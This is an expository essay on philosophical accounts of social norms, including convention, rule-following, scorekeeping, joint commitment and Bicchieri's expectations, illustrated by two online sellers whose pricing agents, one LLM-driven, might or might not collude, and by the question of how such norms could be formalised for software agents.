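# Norms as community commitments, and how to formalise them for software agents

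## Norms, software agents and collusion: the basic ideas

A norm is a standard by which the members of a group treat conduct as correct or incorrect. In many countries, for instance, people treat jumping a queue as wrong, and someone who does it can expect a remark from the people behind. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what norms are. On one view, a norm exists because the members of a community hold themselves and one another to it, and a written rule alone is not enough to create one. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1990s because they were building programs that act for people and interact with other people's programs, and they wanted those programs to follow common standards.

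For example, two sellers who have never met might offer the same dishwasher door seal on an online marketplace. Each uses a program that tracks the rival's listing and adjusts its own seller's price through the day. Collusion is coordination among sellers that keeps prices above, or output below, the level that would result if each acted independently. Societies forbid it because buyers then pay more or go without, even though the sellers have done nothing to make the part better or cheaper.

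The statement "sellers here do not collude" could describe a regularity, a convention, a rule or a norm, and these are easy to confuse.

### Regularity, convention, rule and norm

On the weakest reading, the remark describes a regularity, that these two sellers have not colluded so far. This could have many causes. For example, neither might have thought of it, or both programs might be too crude to keep a high price up for long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth brushing. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but nobody does it because others do, and a purely behavioural account could not distinguish this habit from a shared rule of fairness.

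A convention is more than a habit, because each person's reason for following it depends on the others. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view. Suppose the marketplace lets sellers file the door seal under either of two catalogue headings, and buyers skip any heading with a single offer. Each seller then wants to be where the other is, and neither minds which heading it is. By Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when it is both true and common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) that:

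1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would also prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that at least all but one did.

Filing under the same heading meets all five conditions, but not colluding fails the fourth. A seller who prices independently has no wish for the rival to do the same, because if the rival alone charged too much, its customers would switch to the seller. The economist Robert Sugden has argued for a wider notion of convention that also covers patterns where each party cooperates for as long as the other does. Sugden's example is a pair of academics who swap houses for their sabbaticals and leave them in good order. Two sellers who each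 keep their price high for as long as the other does are doing much the same thing, so on the wider notion collusion, rather than its absence, looks like the convention.

Conventions and norms also differ in what follows a breach. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, illustrate this with pedestrians. Someone who breaks a convention by walking on the left while everyone else keeps right bumps into people, which is penalty enough. Someone who breaks a norm by stopping in the middle of the pavement to greet a friend suffers nothing until another person tells them to move aside, because the crowd walks round them. Like the pedestrian on the left, a seller who files the seal under the empty heading loses buyers, and the rival has no complaint to make.

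Lewis thought that conventions usually become norms, because once a convention is in place, people know that others expect and prefer them to conform, and they tend to reproach anyone who does not. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational people could keep up a Lewisian convention without ever regarding it as a norm. For Gilbert, this shows that Lewis's definition omits something essential, because real conventions are normative by nature. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, distinguish conventions from norms and describe how a norm can grow out of a Lewisian convention on a public staircase. At first people walk anywhere and collide. Then more of them keep left and push past whoever is in the way, and a convention forms. Later, people come to take the same shove as a sign that others there want keeping left to be an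 obligation, and by then there is a norm as well.

A rule, as used here, is an explicit statement of what is required, forbidden or permitted. The marketplace's terms of use might say, "Sellers must not coordinate their prices." Both sellers may have accepted the terms without reading them, and if every trader on the site thinks the clause has no force, the rule exists but is not a norm among them. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar point with an elected dictator who orders everyone to dress in blue, which creates a requirement but not a social norm. A norm can also persist after the corresponding rule is gone. Mellema and colleagues report that many drivers kept to 120 kilometres an hour after the Dutch authorities raised the speed limit on some motorways from 120 to 130.

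A norm also involves an attitude, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal aspect" of rules (Hart used "rule" for much of what is here called a norm). People who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as a reason to act. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare interpret Hart, this distinguishes following a rule from merely having a habit. Later philosophers have tried to define the idea exactly. Gaus (2014) reviews *Explaining Norms*, a book by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, who hold that a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members have normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Such attitudes include believing that one ought to comply, expecting others to comply, and being disposed to resent a breach.

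That definition does not require anyone to comply with the norm. Brennan and the other three defend this with an imagined people who all think it wrong to urinate in public pools, know that the others think so too, and feel guilty about doing it, but all do it, each falsely believing that the rest do not. The four conclude that these people do have the norm. Gaus is wary of relying on how English speakers would use the word "norm", since a concept that misses a few odd cases may still explain behaviour better. In a related real-life case, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share a kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as behaviour that only a norm of sharing explains, even though nobody was sharing.

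A norm against collusion between the two sellers, then, would show in how they respond to a proposal to collude. Suppose one seller writes to the other suggesting that they both charge more. If the norm exists, the other seller regards this as something one does not do, and refuses or complains to the marketplace. The first seller makes excuses rather than dismissing the objection, and each could have predicted the other's reaction. Prices alone would not reveal the norm, because a seller without these attitudes might charge the same prices.

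Two disputes remain open. The first is whether attitudes make a norm, which Dietrich and Spiekermann deny. They imagine a group whose members all dream, independently, that everyone else expects a certain behaviour, and wake up expecting it themselves. They consider this only the illusion of a norm, because nobody has communicated anything. The second dispute concerns their distinction between a norm *for* a group and a norm *by* a group. This matters for the sellers, because buyers, lawmakers and the marketplace operator may all hold that sellers must not collude while the sellers privately see nothing wrong in it. That would be a norm for the sellers, but other people would maintain it.

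### Communities of practice

A new seller would learn little from the terms of use about how the established traders regard such proposals. A group in which people pick up this sort of knowledge by joining in is usually called a community of practice. Jean Lave, a social anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, a teacher with a doctorate in artificial intelligence, introduced the term in *Situated Learning* (1991). According to the overview *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, their study of apprenticeship drew on observations of Yucatec midwives, Vai and Gola tailors, US Navy quartermasters, meat-cutters and members of Alcoholics Anonymous. In each case newcomers start with tasks that matter less to the group and move towards full participation as they become competent. Lave and Wenger called this "legitimate peripheral participation".

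*Communities of practice* (Wenger, 1998) gives such a community three dimensions: a joint enterprise that the members keep renegotiating, their mutual engagement, and a shared repertoire of routines, vocabulary and tools. Wenger drew partly on fieldwork from 1989 and 1990 in the claims office of a large American health insurer. One episode, introduced in the book's *Prologue*, concerns a worksheet that the company made to simplify a calculation, and the trouble that can follow when people carry out a procedure without a good understanding of what it is about. *Communities of practice and social learning systems* (Wenger, 2022) draws the general lesson that when a practitioner follows a procedure, "it is not the procedure that does the following". Wenger holds that even when a group obeys an outside mandate, its practice is its own response to that mandate. Over time, the members also develop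 criteria for recognising someone as one of them, which Wenger calls a regime of competence.

Spare-parts dealers who have traded tips and grievances on the same forum for years may well be a community of practice, and a newcomer would soon learn which pricing moves the others consider barely honest. Two sellers who have never met don't qualify. But a cartel fits the description at least as well as the forum does. It has an enterprise, regular dealings and a repertoire of signals, and under its regime of competence, a good member is one who can resist cutting prices. Wenger grants that a community of practice can be harmful. The educationalist Mark Tennant thought that the early work nonetheless tended to romanticise such groups and neglected questions of power and public accountability. He also questioned the premise that it makes no sense to speak of knowledge apart from a context.

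Lave and Wenger's theory is about learning. In the extracts that New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* reprints, they call their central idea an "analytical viewpoint on learning", and in his later book Wenger describes his focus as learning through social participation. Wenger comes nearest to a claim about norms in the remark, in New Learning Online's *Wenger on Learning in Communities of Practice*, that a community establishes "by its very practice" what a competent participant is, but this is still a claim about competence. The philosophical claim that a norm gets its authority from the community's practice goes further and needs separate arguments. One is that a written rule would need another rule to say how to apply it, and so on without end. A reader can accept all of Lave and Wenger's findings about tailors and midwives and still think that collusion is wrong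 because of what it does to buyers, whatever any group of traders thinks of it.

### Software agents and open systems

Each seller leaves pricing to a software agent, a program that acts for someone and chooses its own actions. One seller's agent may follow a very simple rule, pricing slightly below the cheapest rival but never below cost. The other's may be an LLM agent, which is driven by a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. Software called scaffolding connects the model to the listings and lets it post prices. The agent's instructions might be a line of English, such as "keep this listing profitable and stay within the law". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes such agents as far more flexible than traditional automated systems, but with risks that are particularly hard to manage, because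 the model's unpredictability compounds with each decision the agent makes.

In older agent systems, as *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) recounts, designers wrote norms as formal, machine-readable statements whose effects they could verify. For LLM agents, norms are mostly stated in ordinary language or implicit in what the model absorbed during training. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), both kinds of agent would need to identify which norms are relevant, detect whether someone has complied, and decide whether to comply themselves in view of the consequences. An agent can only make that last decision if it is able to break the norm.

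A marketplace like this one is an open system. Agents built by different parties join and leave it, and the operator cannot inspect their internals. If one company had built both pricing agents, it could change the code of any agent that misbehaved and would hardly need the idea of a norm. The operator of an open system can work only with what passes between the agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces one response to this limit through the "electronic institutions" of the early 2000s, in which designers fixed the roles, the admissible messages and the order of steps without changing the agents' internals.

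A marketplace operator can make some violations impossible, which specialists call regimentation. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a school that puts up a barrier where parents must not park. A marketplace can likewise reject a negative price or close the message channel between sellers. It cannot block collusion this way, because no particular price is forbidden. Two agents may raise their prices on the same morning because they are coordinating, or because the manufacturer has started charging both sellers more. The operator therefore has to leave the violation possible, make known what it expects, and respond when an agent falls short. An agent can also take a norm of this kind into account when it plans. Mellema and colleagues describe a cyclist who leaves early for a meeting so as to get there without breaking the traffic rules.

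For any of this, the operator has to put something into a form that a program can use. Storing the sentence from the terms of use would not be enough, because both sellers ticked it without reading it. The price history would not be enough either, because it would look the same whether or not anyone thought collusion wrong. The traders' responses to one another distinguish the norm from both, and people learn those responses largely by taking part. If a norm consists in what a community does, it is unclear what exactly one would write down for a machine.

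## Philosophical arguments that norms rest on practice

According to an argument that goes back to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), no amount of text can make a rule cover every case. If "Sellers must not coordinate their prices" is too vague for a machine, the marketplace can add definitions, examples and exceptions, but on this argument the longer text would still leave some cases open.

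### The regress of rules

The argument goes like this:

1. To follow a rule, someone has to apply it to the case in hand.
2. People can apply a rule rightly or wrongly.
3. If acting correctly always means following a rule, there must be a second rule that separates right applications of the first from wrong ones.
4. Someone has to apply the second rule too, and can get it wrong, so there must be a third, and so on without end.
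5. People do manage to follow rules. So at some point they must act correctly without consulting a further rule.

Suppose one seller's agent waits each morning for the rival's price and then matches it. To settle whether this is coordination, the operator adds a sentence: "To coordinate is to set a price on the basis of an understanding with another seller." Somebody then has to decide whether two agents that have matched each other for six months have an understanding. A third sentence defining "understanding" would only add more words that somebody has to decide how to apply. In practice, the operator stops adding sentences once the people concerned can apply the rule without them.

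Rouse (2007), in *Practice Theory*, quotes Wittgenstein's conclusion that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". This grasp shows in what people do when they obey the rule or go against it. Social theorists often use the word "practice" for whatever underlies this ability.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the problem harder to shrug off in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that every addition you have ever done involved numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

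- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic says that if you want to go on using the word "plus" as you always have, you should answer 5. Kripke agrees that this claim is crazy, but says that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. The sceptic allows you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind, so forgetting what you meant can't be the problem.

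Such a fact is surprisingly hard to find. It can't just be that you learned a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, because the sceptic can give "count" a deviant reading too. Your disposition to answer with the sum doesn't settle the matter either. Some numbers are too long for you to add in a lifetime, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from plus only there. Also, someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is disposed to give the answers that result, but those answers are still wrong. Plus is simpler than quus, which is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about what you meant, but the sceptic wants to know what would make any such hypothesis true.

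Kripke was not persuaded that programs escape this problem, even though a pocket calculator never interprets anything. If a calculator with a loose connection shows 5 for 68 + 57, its circuits have done what circuits in that condition do. Calling the 5 an error depends on what people built the calculator for. Matthias Kiesselbach makes the same point about brains in *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, where he argues that appealing to machinery doesn't explain how anyone tells that it is working properly. The marketplace could install a filter that flags every pair of identical prices, but whether the filter enforces the clause or some other rule that nobody intended would depend on what people there count as coordination.

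Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. Members of a speech community may say that someone means plus if, in enough cases, that person's answers agree with theirs. Reiland's *Rule‐Following II* surveys recent alternatives. Some philosophers, including Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, reject part of Kripke's set-up. They accept that a word has correct and incorrect uses but deny that this alone obliges anyone to do anything. Their doubt matters less for a norm against collusion, because such a norm is directly about what people ought to do.

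### Regulism and regularism

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom uses these arguments against two views of what norms are. One of them, regulism, holds that norms are explicit rules, whether on paper or in someone's head, and this leads to the regress.

Regularists try to stop the regress by saying that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. At some point, they say, people stop consulting rules and simply act as everyone else does. According to Rouse, this is the most common account of how practices solve Wittgenstein's problem. Brandom's main objection, the "gerrymandering problem", is that any finite run of behaviour fits indefinitely many regularities. Suppose the two door-seal sellers have changed their prices 300 times, always without regard to any understanding with each other. Their record fits "sellers price independently". If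 the part is still in production, the record also fits "sellers price independently until the manufacturer discontinues the part". If the sellers agree on a high price once the part is discontinued, they break the first regularity but not the second, and nothing in the record makes either one the norm. A longer record would not help, because it would also fit indefinitely many regularities.

Even if one could single out the right regularity, departing from it would not in itself be a mistake. When a planet departs from its predicted orbit, astronomers conclude that the prediction was wrong, not that the planet made a mistake. If the sellers start to collude after a year of independent pricing, a regularist can report that the pattern has ended but cannot say that the sellers acted incorrectly.

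### Scorekeeping and accountability

Brandom's alternative starts from normative attitudes, that is, people treating one another's acts as correct or incorrect. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a hut only if they display a certain kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. In doing so, they treat entering without a leaf as incorrect, even if nobody has put the rule into words. But the beating by itself might be just another regularity in their behaviour. So Brandom also considers a community where the penalty is exclusion from the weekly festival. Exclusion is a penalty only if people already distinguish between those who may attend and those who may not, so the sanction for breaking one norm depends on another norm.

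Brandom's full account is a theory of how language works, which he calls "deontic scorekeeping" ("deontic" means to do with obligation and permission). Each participant keeps track of what everyone is committed to and entitled to. Fossen's *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism* describes three attitudes. To *attribute* a commitment is to treat someone as having it. To *acknowledge* one is to attribute it to oneself. To *undertake* one is to do something that entitles others to attribute it. People can therefore undertake commitments they don't acknowledge.

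For example, one of the sellers might write on the dealers' forum, "I set my own prices and discuss them with nobody." Readers attribute a commitment to this seller. A week later the seller's agent offers the rival's agent a truce, and the rival complains. Readers of the complaint count the offer as a breach and trust the seller less, while the seller, who never looks at the agent's messages, believes they have done nothing wrong. In Brandom's terms, the significance of the forum post and of the offer is the difference each made to the scores that people keep. There is no single official score, though software versions of the idea often have one. Brandom says that people's attitudes "institute" normative statuses such as being committed or entitled, and much of the criticism of his theory concerns that verb.

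*Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning* (Brandom 1998) gives a second argument against relying on rules alone, which does not need the regress. Take the reasoning "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie". People who accept this as good reasoning for any bank employee already treat the necktie as required. The sentence "Bank employees ought to wear neckties" puts their acceptance into words, but the reasoning was already complete without it. Such reasoning also has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, both because the list would be infinite and because nobody knows beforehand what belongs on it. For example, a dry, well-made match will light if you strike it, but not in a very strong electromagnetic field. It will light there if a Faraday cage shields it from the field, but not if you have also pumped out the oxygen. Adding "other things being equal" acknowledges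 that there are exceptions but does not identify them.

The same goes for prices. "My rival has charged more since Monday, so I may charge more too" is normally fine, but not if the two sellers talked on Sunday night, unless they discussed a safety recall. Someone who dismisses Kripke's sceptic and thinks people can apply ordinary words perfectly well still faces this problem when drafting the marketplace's terms.

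Joseph Rouse, a philosopher of science, applies a similar idea to practices in general. In his view, an act belongs to a practice if others can properly hold the person who did it to account for taking part in that practice rightly or wrongly. Holding someone accountable is itself part of the practice, and people can do it badly. If a dealer accuses a rival of collusion when the manufacturer has raised its prices, the other dealers will probably criticise the accusation. These responses hold the practice together, even if the participants behave differently from one another. To show how such a response differs from a description, Rouse gives the example of a parent who tells a child, "We don't hit other children, do we?" This works as a correction even if the child has just hit someone, which would make it inaccurate as a description of what the family does.

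Rouse also holds that what is at stake in a practice stays open to dispute. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that the tradition of Judaism consists partly in a continuous argument over what it means to be a Jew. Dealers might argue in the same way over whether matching a rival's price automatically is ordinary competition or a way of avoiding competition. Rouse thinks that the norm itself is unsettled and that the argument is part of how the dealers settle it, whereas most people would assume that there is a right answer the dealers have yet to find. In *An Interview with Joseph Rouse* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Rouse, 2025), he adds that people sometimes have to violate a norm to live up to why it matters.

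### The case for written rules

The best defence of rules comes from H. L. A. Hart, who agreed with much of this. He argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a group has a social rule when most members conform to it, criticise those who deviate, and regard the rule as a standard for everyone and the criticism as justified. He also recognised the regress, pointing out that principles for interpreting rules are themselves rules in general words and so need interpretation too.

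Hart thought that the wording of a rule still matters, because general words have a core of settled meaning as well as a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers an ordinary car, though people may disagree about roller skates. Kripke's sceptic shows that a deviant reading of "vehicle" is possible, but not that anyone applying the rule actually doubts that it covers the car.

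People can also learn more from a sentence than from an example. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to guess whether it matters which hand his father used, or where he put the hat. Another father tells his son that men and boys must take their hats off in church, so his son doesn't have to guess. The first boy faces an everyday version of the gerrymandering problem, and a rule stated in words is a good remedy for someone who already speaks the language.

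In Hart's view, a community with only unwritten obligations would have three defects. People unsure what the rules required would have no text or official to consult. They could not change a rule deliberately. And disputes over whether someone had broken a rule could go on indefinitely, because nobody would have the authority to end them. Legal systems remedy these defects with further rules about how to recognise and change the others and settle disputes about them. But the rule of recognition, which officials use to identify what counts as law, exists only because they use it and treat it as binding, so even Hart's legal system rests on a practice.

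The two door-seal sellers still have good reason to want a written clause. A newcomer who has never visited the dealers' forum can read it before listing anything. If the operator suspends a seller, the seller can quote the clause and argue that it does not cover what the agent did. If the standard exists only in established dealers' habits, an outsider has little to base an argument on, and the dealers can change the standard to suit themselves. Rouse could reply that arguing over a clause is itself part of a practice. That is true, but the newcomer is still better off with the clause. Brandom and Rouse deny only that written rules are enough without practice.

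### Does the practice view escape the regress?

People can criticise an act rightly or wrongly, so the practice view may have a regress of its own. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment. Brandom's Pragmatist Take on Rule-Following*, puts the problem as a dilemma. If normative attitudes are just dispositions to react in certain ways, they amount to another regularity, even if the reactions include punishment. If only *correct* attitudes count, the account assumes the correctness it was supposed to explain. The philosopher Gideon Rosen compared this second option to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. Kiesselbach defends Brandom but admits that the stories about sanctions have convinced few serious readers by themselves. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* likewise ranks the first chapter among the most unsatisfactory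 parts of the book.

Brandom accepts the circle. He says that one can replace talk of what people are committed to only with talk of the attitudes they *ought* to adopt, and that anyone who raises the question is already taking part in practices of this kind. In *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, Kiesselbach uses the example of paper money to try to show that such a circle can be harmless. A euro note has value because many people are prepared to exchange goods for it. Once it has value, each of them is right to accept it and would be mistaken to refuse it. The attitudes support one another, so the circle is part of the system of exchange, and the explanation merely describes it. An economist who comments on the market is inside the circle too. If she sincerely says that a note is worth one loaf of bread when everyone else thinks it is worth two, people will rush to trade with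 her.

The example shows that attitudes can make one another appropriate, but it is less clear that this produces a norm. Someone who refuses good money is worse off, as with any breach of a convention, but nobody else has to think the refusal wrong. A dealer who turns down a profitable offer to collude also loses money, even though the norm supports refusing. Brandom's best defence may be that he never promised to explain norms to someone who had none. Rouse openly holds that normativity cannot be reduced to anything else, but that one can still describe how it works. Neither explains norms entirely in terms of causes and dispositions.

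### Can a whole community be wrong?

A problem with Kripke's appeal to agreement is that if being right just means agreeing with one's community, the community as a whole cannot be wrong. If every dealer on the forum came to approve of price-fixing, price-fixing would be correct there.

Brandom rejects a community verdict, partly for this reason and partly because it treats the community as a person who could pass judgement. As Fossen explains, Brandom relies instead on differences between participants. Every scorekeeper distinguishes what others are committed to from what they think they are committed to. By being open to challenge, people learn to apply the same distinction to themselves. So a dealer on the price-fixing forum can sensibly ask whether everyone there, herself included, has got it wrong. Scorekeepers share the distinction between being correct and seeming correct, but they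 can disagree about where it falls. Nobody keeps a score that overrides all the others, and Brandom accepts that "there is never any final answer to what is correct".

Hart had made the related point that a scorer's ruling in a game can be final and still be wrong, because the scorer is trying to apply the scoring rule. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, the players would be playing a different game.

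Brandom's distinction probably doesn't give critics all they want. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, he grants that there is "lots of room for dispute" about whether his account delivers enough objectivity. The account allows for the thought that a cartel is wrong, but gives no reason to think so. Fossen offers critics the idea of a "farcical" practice, one that people merely treat as if it created genuine commitments. A buyer could see the cartel's talk of loyalty and cheating as farcical. But the cartel could see competition law the same way, and on Fossen's reading of Brandom there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between these two views.

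The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem for Hart. A vegetarian may say that people already have a duty not to kill animals for food, even though no such practice exists. In a postscript published in 1994, after his death, Hart conceded that his account fits conventional social rules but does not explain morality. The same concession seems right for the sellers. The responses of dealers and buyers may explain how a norm against collusion comes to exist among them. Showing that they *should* have one requires an argument from collusion's effects on buyers, and that argument would be just as good on a site without the norm.

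### What participants share, and who they are

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the social theorist Stephen Turner argued against the idea that members of a practice share a hidden understanding that newcomers gradually absorb. Part of his case is that many different hidden assumptions would fit the same behaviour, so there is no good evidence for any one of them. He also asks how the same assumption could get into everyone's head, since ordinary teaching in words is error-prone and a channel for passing on unspoken knowledge would have to be far more reliable. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, Turner considers whether that channel could be mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when someone makes a movement and when they see another person make it. He replies that these cells respond only to what people can see or hear, and that the copying is imperfect, since none of the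 millions of people who watched Tiger Woods's golf swing every week copied it exactly.

Turner thinks people have individual habits that look similar from outside, though each person acquires them through a different history of feedback. Two dealers might both refuse to fix prices, one after an expensive lawsuit and the other out of dislike for a rival. Turner would see no need for a shared understanding to explain both refusals.

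In the interview with Shove and colleagues, Rouse calls these criticisms "spot on" but says that Turner overlooked a third option, in which a practice consists in people holding one another to account. They then need not have the same thing in their heads, or even behave in the same way. Turner remains suspicious of this account. He asks whether there are any normative facts to explain beyond habits and their causes, and whether Rouse has to place them in a separate realm. He also says that the choice between such accounts is in a sense a matter of taste, because they differ mainly over what needs explaining. The operator of an open marketplace perhaps doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the operator cannot see inside the agents anyway, and neither Turner nor Rouse thinks that a newcomer needs an exact copy of what is in the other dealers' heads.

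It matters more whose responses count. The members of a cartel treat a price cut as cheating, while buyers and most other dealers treat the cartel's high price as cheating. The price cut is incorrect if the community is the cartel, but the high price is incorrect if the community is the whole marketplace. Rouse's account partly answers this, because he draws the boundaries of a practice by how acts bear on one another. A high price bears directly on buyers, so it would be odd to leave their complaints out of the practice of selling door seals. But buyers who never find out about the cartel cannot complain, and those who find out may have no power to change anything.

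Fossen distinguishes the participants in a practice from the objects it merely involves, such as the bricks in bricklaying. People hold bricklayers to account, but ordinarily not the bricks. On Brandom's view, whether something counts as a participant is itself a normative question, because it depends on whether it would be appropriate to treat it as one. A program that always undercuts the cheapest rival seems closer to a brick, and a complaint about it should go to the seller. An LLM agent can answer a complaint, apologise and offer a reason, so the other dealers may start to treat it as a participant. They could also argue over whether they would be right to do so.

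### What the argument leaves to observation

The regress argument and the gerrymandering problem explain why neither the clause nor the price history amounts to the norm. They give weaker support to the further conclusion that a community's practice supplies what is missing. The regress shows only that people must at some point apply rules without consulting further ones, and some readers of Wittgenstein think that a lone castaway could do this without a community. The case for a community is stronger for norms about how people treat one another, because such norms involve criticism and complaint, which normally come from someone else.

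Arguments of this kind cannot establish whether the dealers on a particular site have a norm against collusion. They also cannot settle what keeps such norms in place. Margaret Gilbert attributes this to joint commitments, and Cristina Bicchieri to people's expectations of one another. The arguments do give a reason to examine how dealers treat someone who makes an unfair accusation, as well as how they respond to a proposal to collude. This evidence can be hard to interpret. If a dealer proposes a price-fixing deal on the forum and nobody objects, the others may approve, or they may each disapprove and be waiting for someone else to object.

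## Studies of human groups and what holds their norms in place

Suppose the dealers who stay silent about a price-fixing proposal all disapprove of it and would refuse if the others did, but each wrongly believes that the others approve. Do they have a norm against collusion? The answer is different under each of three accounts of what a community's commitment consists of.

### Joint commitment

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts with how a decision commits the person who makes it. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because she never changed her mind. A joint commitment is the equivalent for two or more people, whose wills together commit all of them "as one". In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to enter the commitment, and it is common knowledge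 that they have all done so. If Bob asks Lily to dance and she says yes, that is enough to jointly commit them to dancing.

Sophia could have cancelled her decision alone, but neither Bob nor Lily can cancel theirs without the other, unless they have some special understanding. Each has the standing to demand that the other go through with it, and to rebuke them for walking off. Gilbert distinguishes this standing from justification, since someone can have the standing to make a demand that it would be wrong to make in the circumstances.

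Gilbert holds that social rules, conventions and agreements all have a joint commitment at their core, because they all give people this standing and a joint commitment is its most plausible source. In *Joint Commitment* she argues this only for agreements, the easiest case, because people who make an agreement obviously express their readiness to be jointly committed.

On this account, the silent dealers have expressed nothing, so they have no norm against collusion unless they committed themselves to one earlier. A formal model would need a single record for the whole group, listing the parties, what they are committed to, and the expressions that created the commitment. It would have to let any party demand compliance from any other, and prevent any party from deleting the record alone.

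In *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, Valentini (2024) discusses norms that exist as social facts, from table manners to legal systems. In her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), she doubts that joint commitments underlie all such norms. If she skipped a queue and someone told her she was violating their joint commitment, she would not know what commitment they meant. Visitors to a foreign country also have to respect norms they had no part in creating. For Valentini, a norm exists when people widely and publicly accept it, meaning they believe people ought to follow it and firmly intend it to serve as a general standard. She argues that others should respect the norm because it matters to those who hold it, which she calls the agency-respect principle in *Response to My Critics* (2024). The principle covers only commitments that are authentic, morally permissible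 and not too burdensome to respect.

Titus Stahl, one of the critics she answers there, thinks this leaves out what members of a group owe one another. If the members of a family all hold that they should ring each other on birthdays and one of them forgets, any of the others can complain that he has broken "our norm", but a stranger who feels just as strongly about birthday calls cannot. Similarly, a religious group and a secular temperance movement may both hold that nobody should drink, and each may know that the other agrees, but neither would accept criticism from the other. Stahl adds a condition to Valentini's account that members must accept criticism from one another as representatives of the group, and feel entitled to give it. He drops Gilbert's requirement that people first express their readiness, because most of us pick up these attitudes as we grow up. On his account, strangers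 at a bus stop can therefore be jointly committed to queuing.

Stahl seems right about the birthday calls. But he treats joint commitment as a pattern of attitudes people have towards fellow members, which is very different from the Bob and Lily case. He also accepts Valentini's point about visitors. To represent his version, a model would have to store whose criticism each agent accepts.

### Conditional preferences

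The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by what people prefer and expect. In Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a rule R is a social norm in a population, for a certain type of situation, if a large enough part of the population meets two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to conform to R in these situations, provided they believe that
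   - enough people conform to it (an *empirical expectation*), and
   - enough people expect them to conform, and may be prepared to punish them if they don't (a *normative expectation*).

The population *follows* the norm if enough of these people also believe that both expectations are met. How many is "enough" can differ from person to person. Bicchieri uses "prefer" to mean what someone would choose, all things considered. In her example from *Diagnosing Norms*, a person who loves chocolate but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. People can therefore prefer to follow a norm they dislike.

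By this definition the silent dealers have a norm against collusion but are not following it. They know the rule and would follow it if they thought the others did. Psychologists call this situation pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone behaves alike and each person wrongly infers that the others approve of the behaviour. Pluralistic ignorance can also sustain a bad norm. Bicchieri cites a UNICEF study of violence against children in which many caregivers who disapproved of physical punishment used it anyway (the median across countries was 50 per cent). She suggests that they saw other parents hitting their children, or saw the bruises, and assumed that those parents approved.

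Bicchieri thinks that we need social norms where people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Her example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | You get 0, other gets 4 |
| **You defect** | You get 4, other gets 0 | 1 each |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about money does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against someone who cooperates, and finally cooperating with someone who defects. This player cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate, so the norm turns the dilemma into a coordination problem.

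For the two sellers of the door seal, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting, so the norm that solves their dilemma is a norm of collusion. A norm against collusion solves a problem only if we count the buyers as players too.

A model of Bicchieri's account would need to specify, for each agent, how many others it thinks comply, how many it thinks expect compliance, and how high each figure must be before the agent conforms. Researchers have since tried to measure such expectations in LLM agents.

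### Attitudes that the group knows about

Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that a group has a norm only if enough members have the matching normative attitudes and enough of them know this. The silent dealers have the attitudes but don't know that the others share them, so on this account they have no norm yet. They would soon have one if somebody objected and the others joined in.

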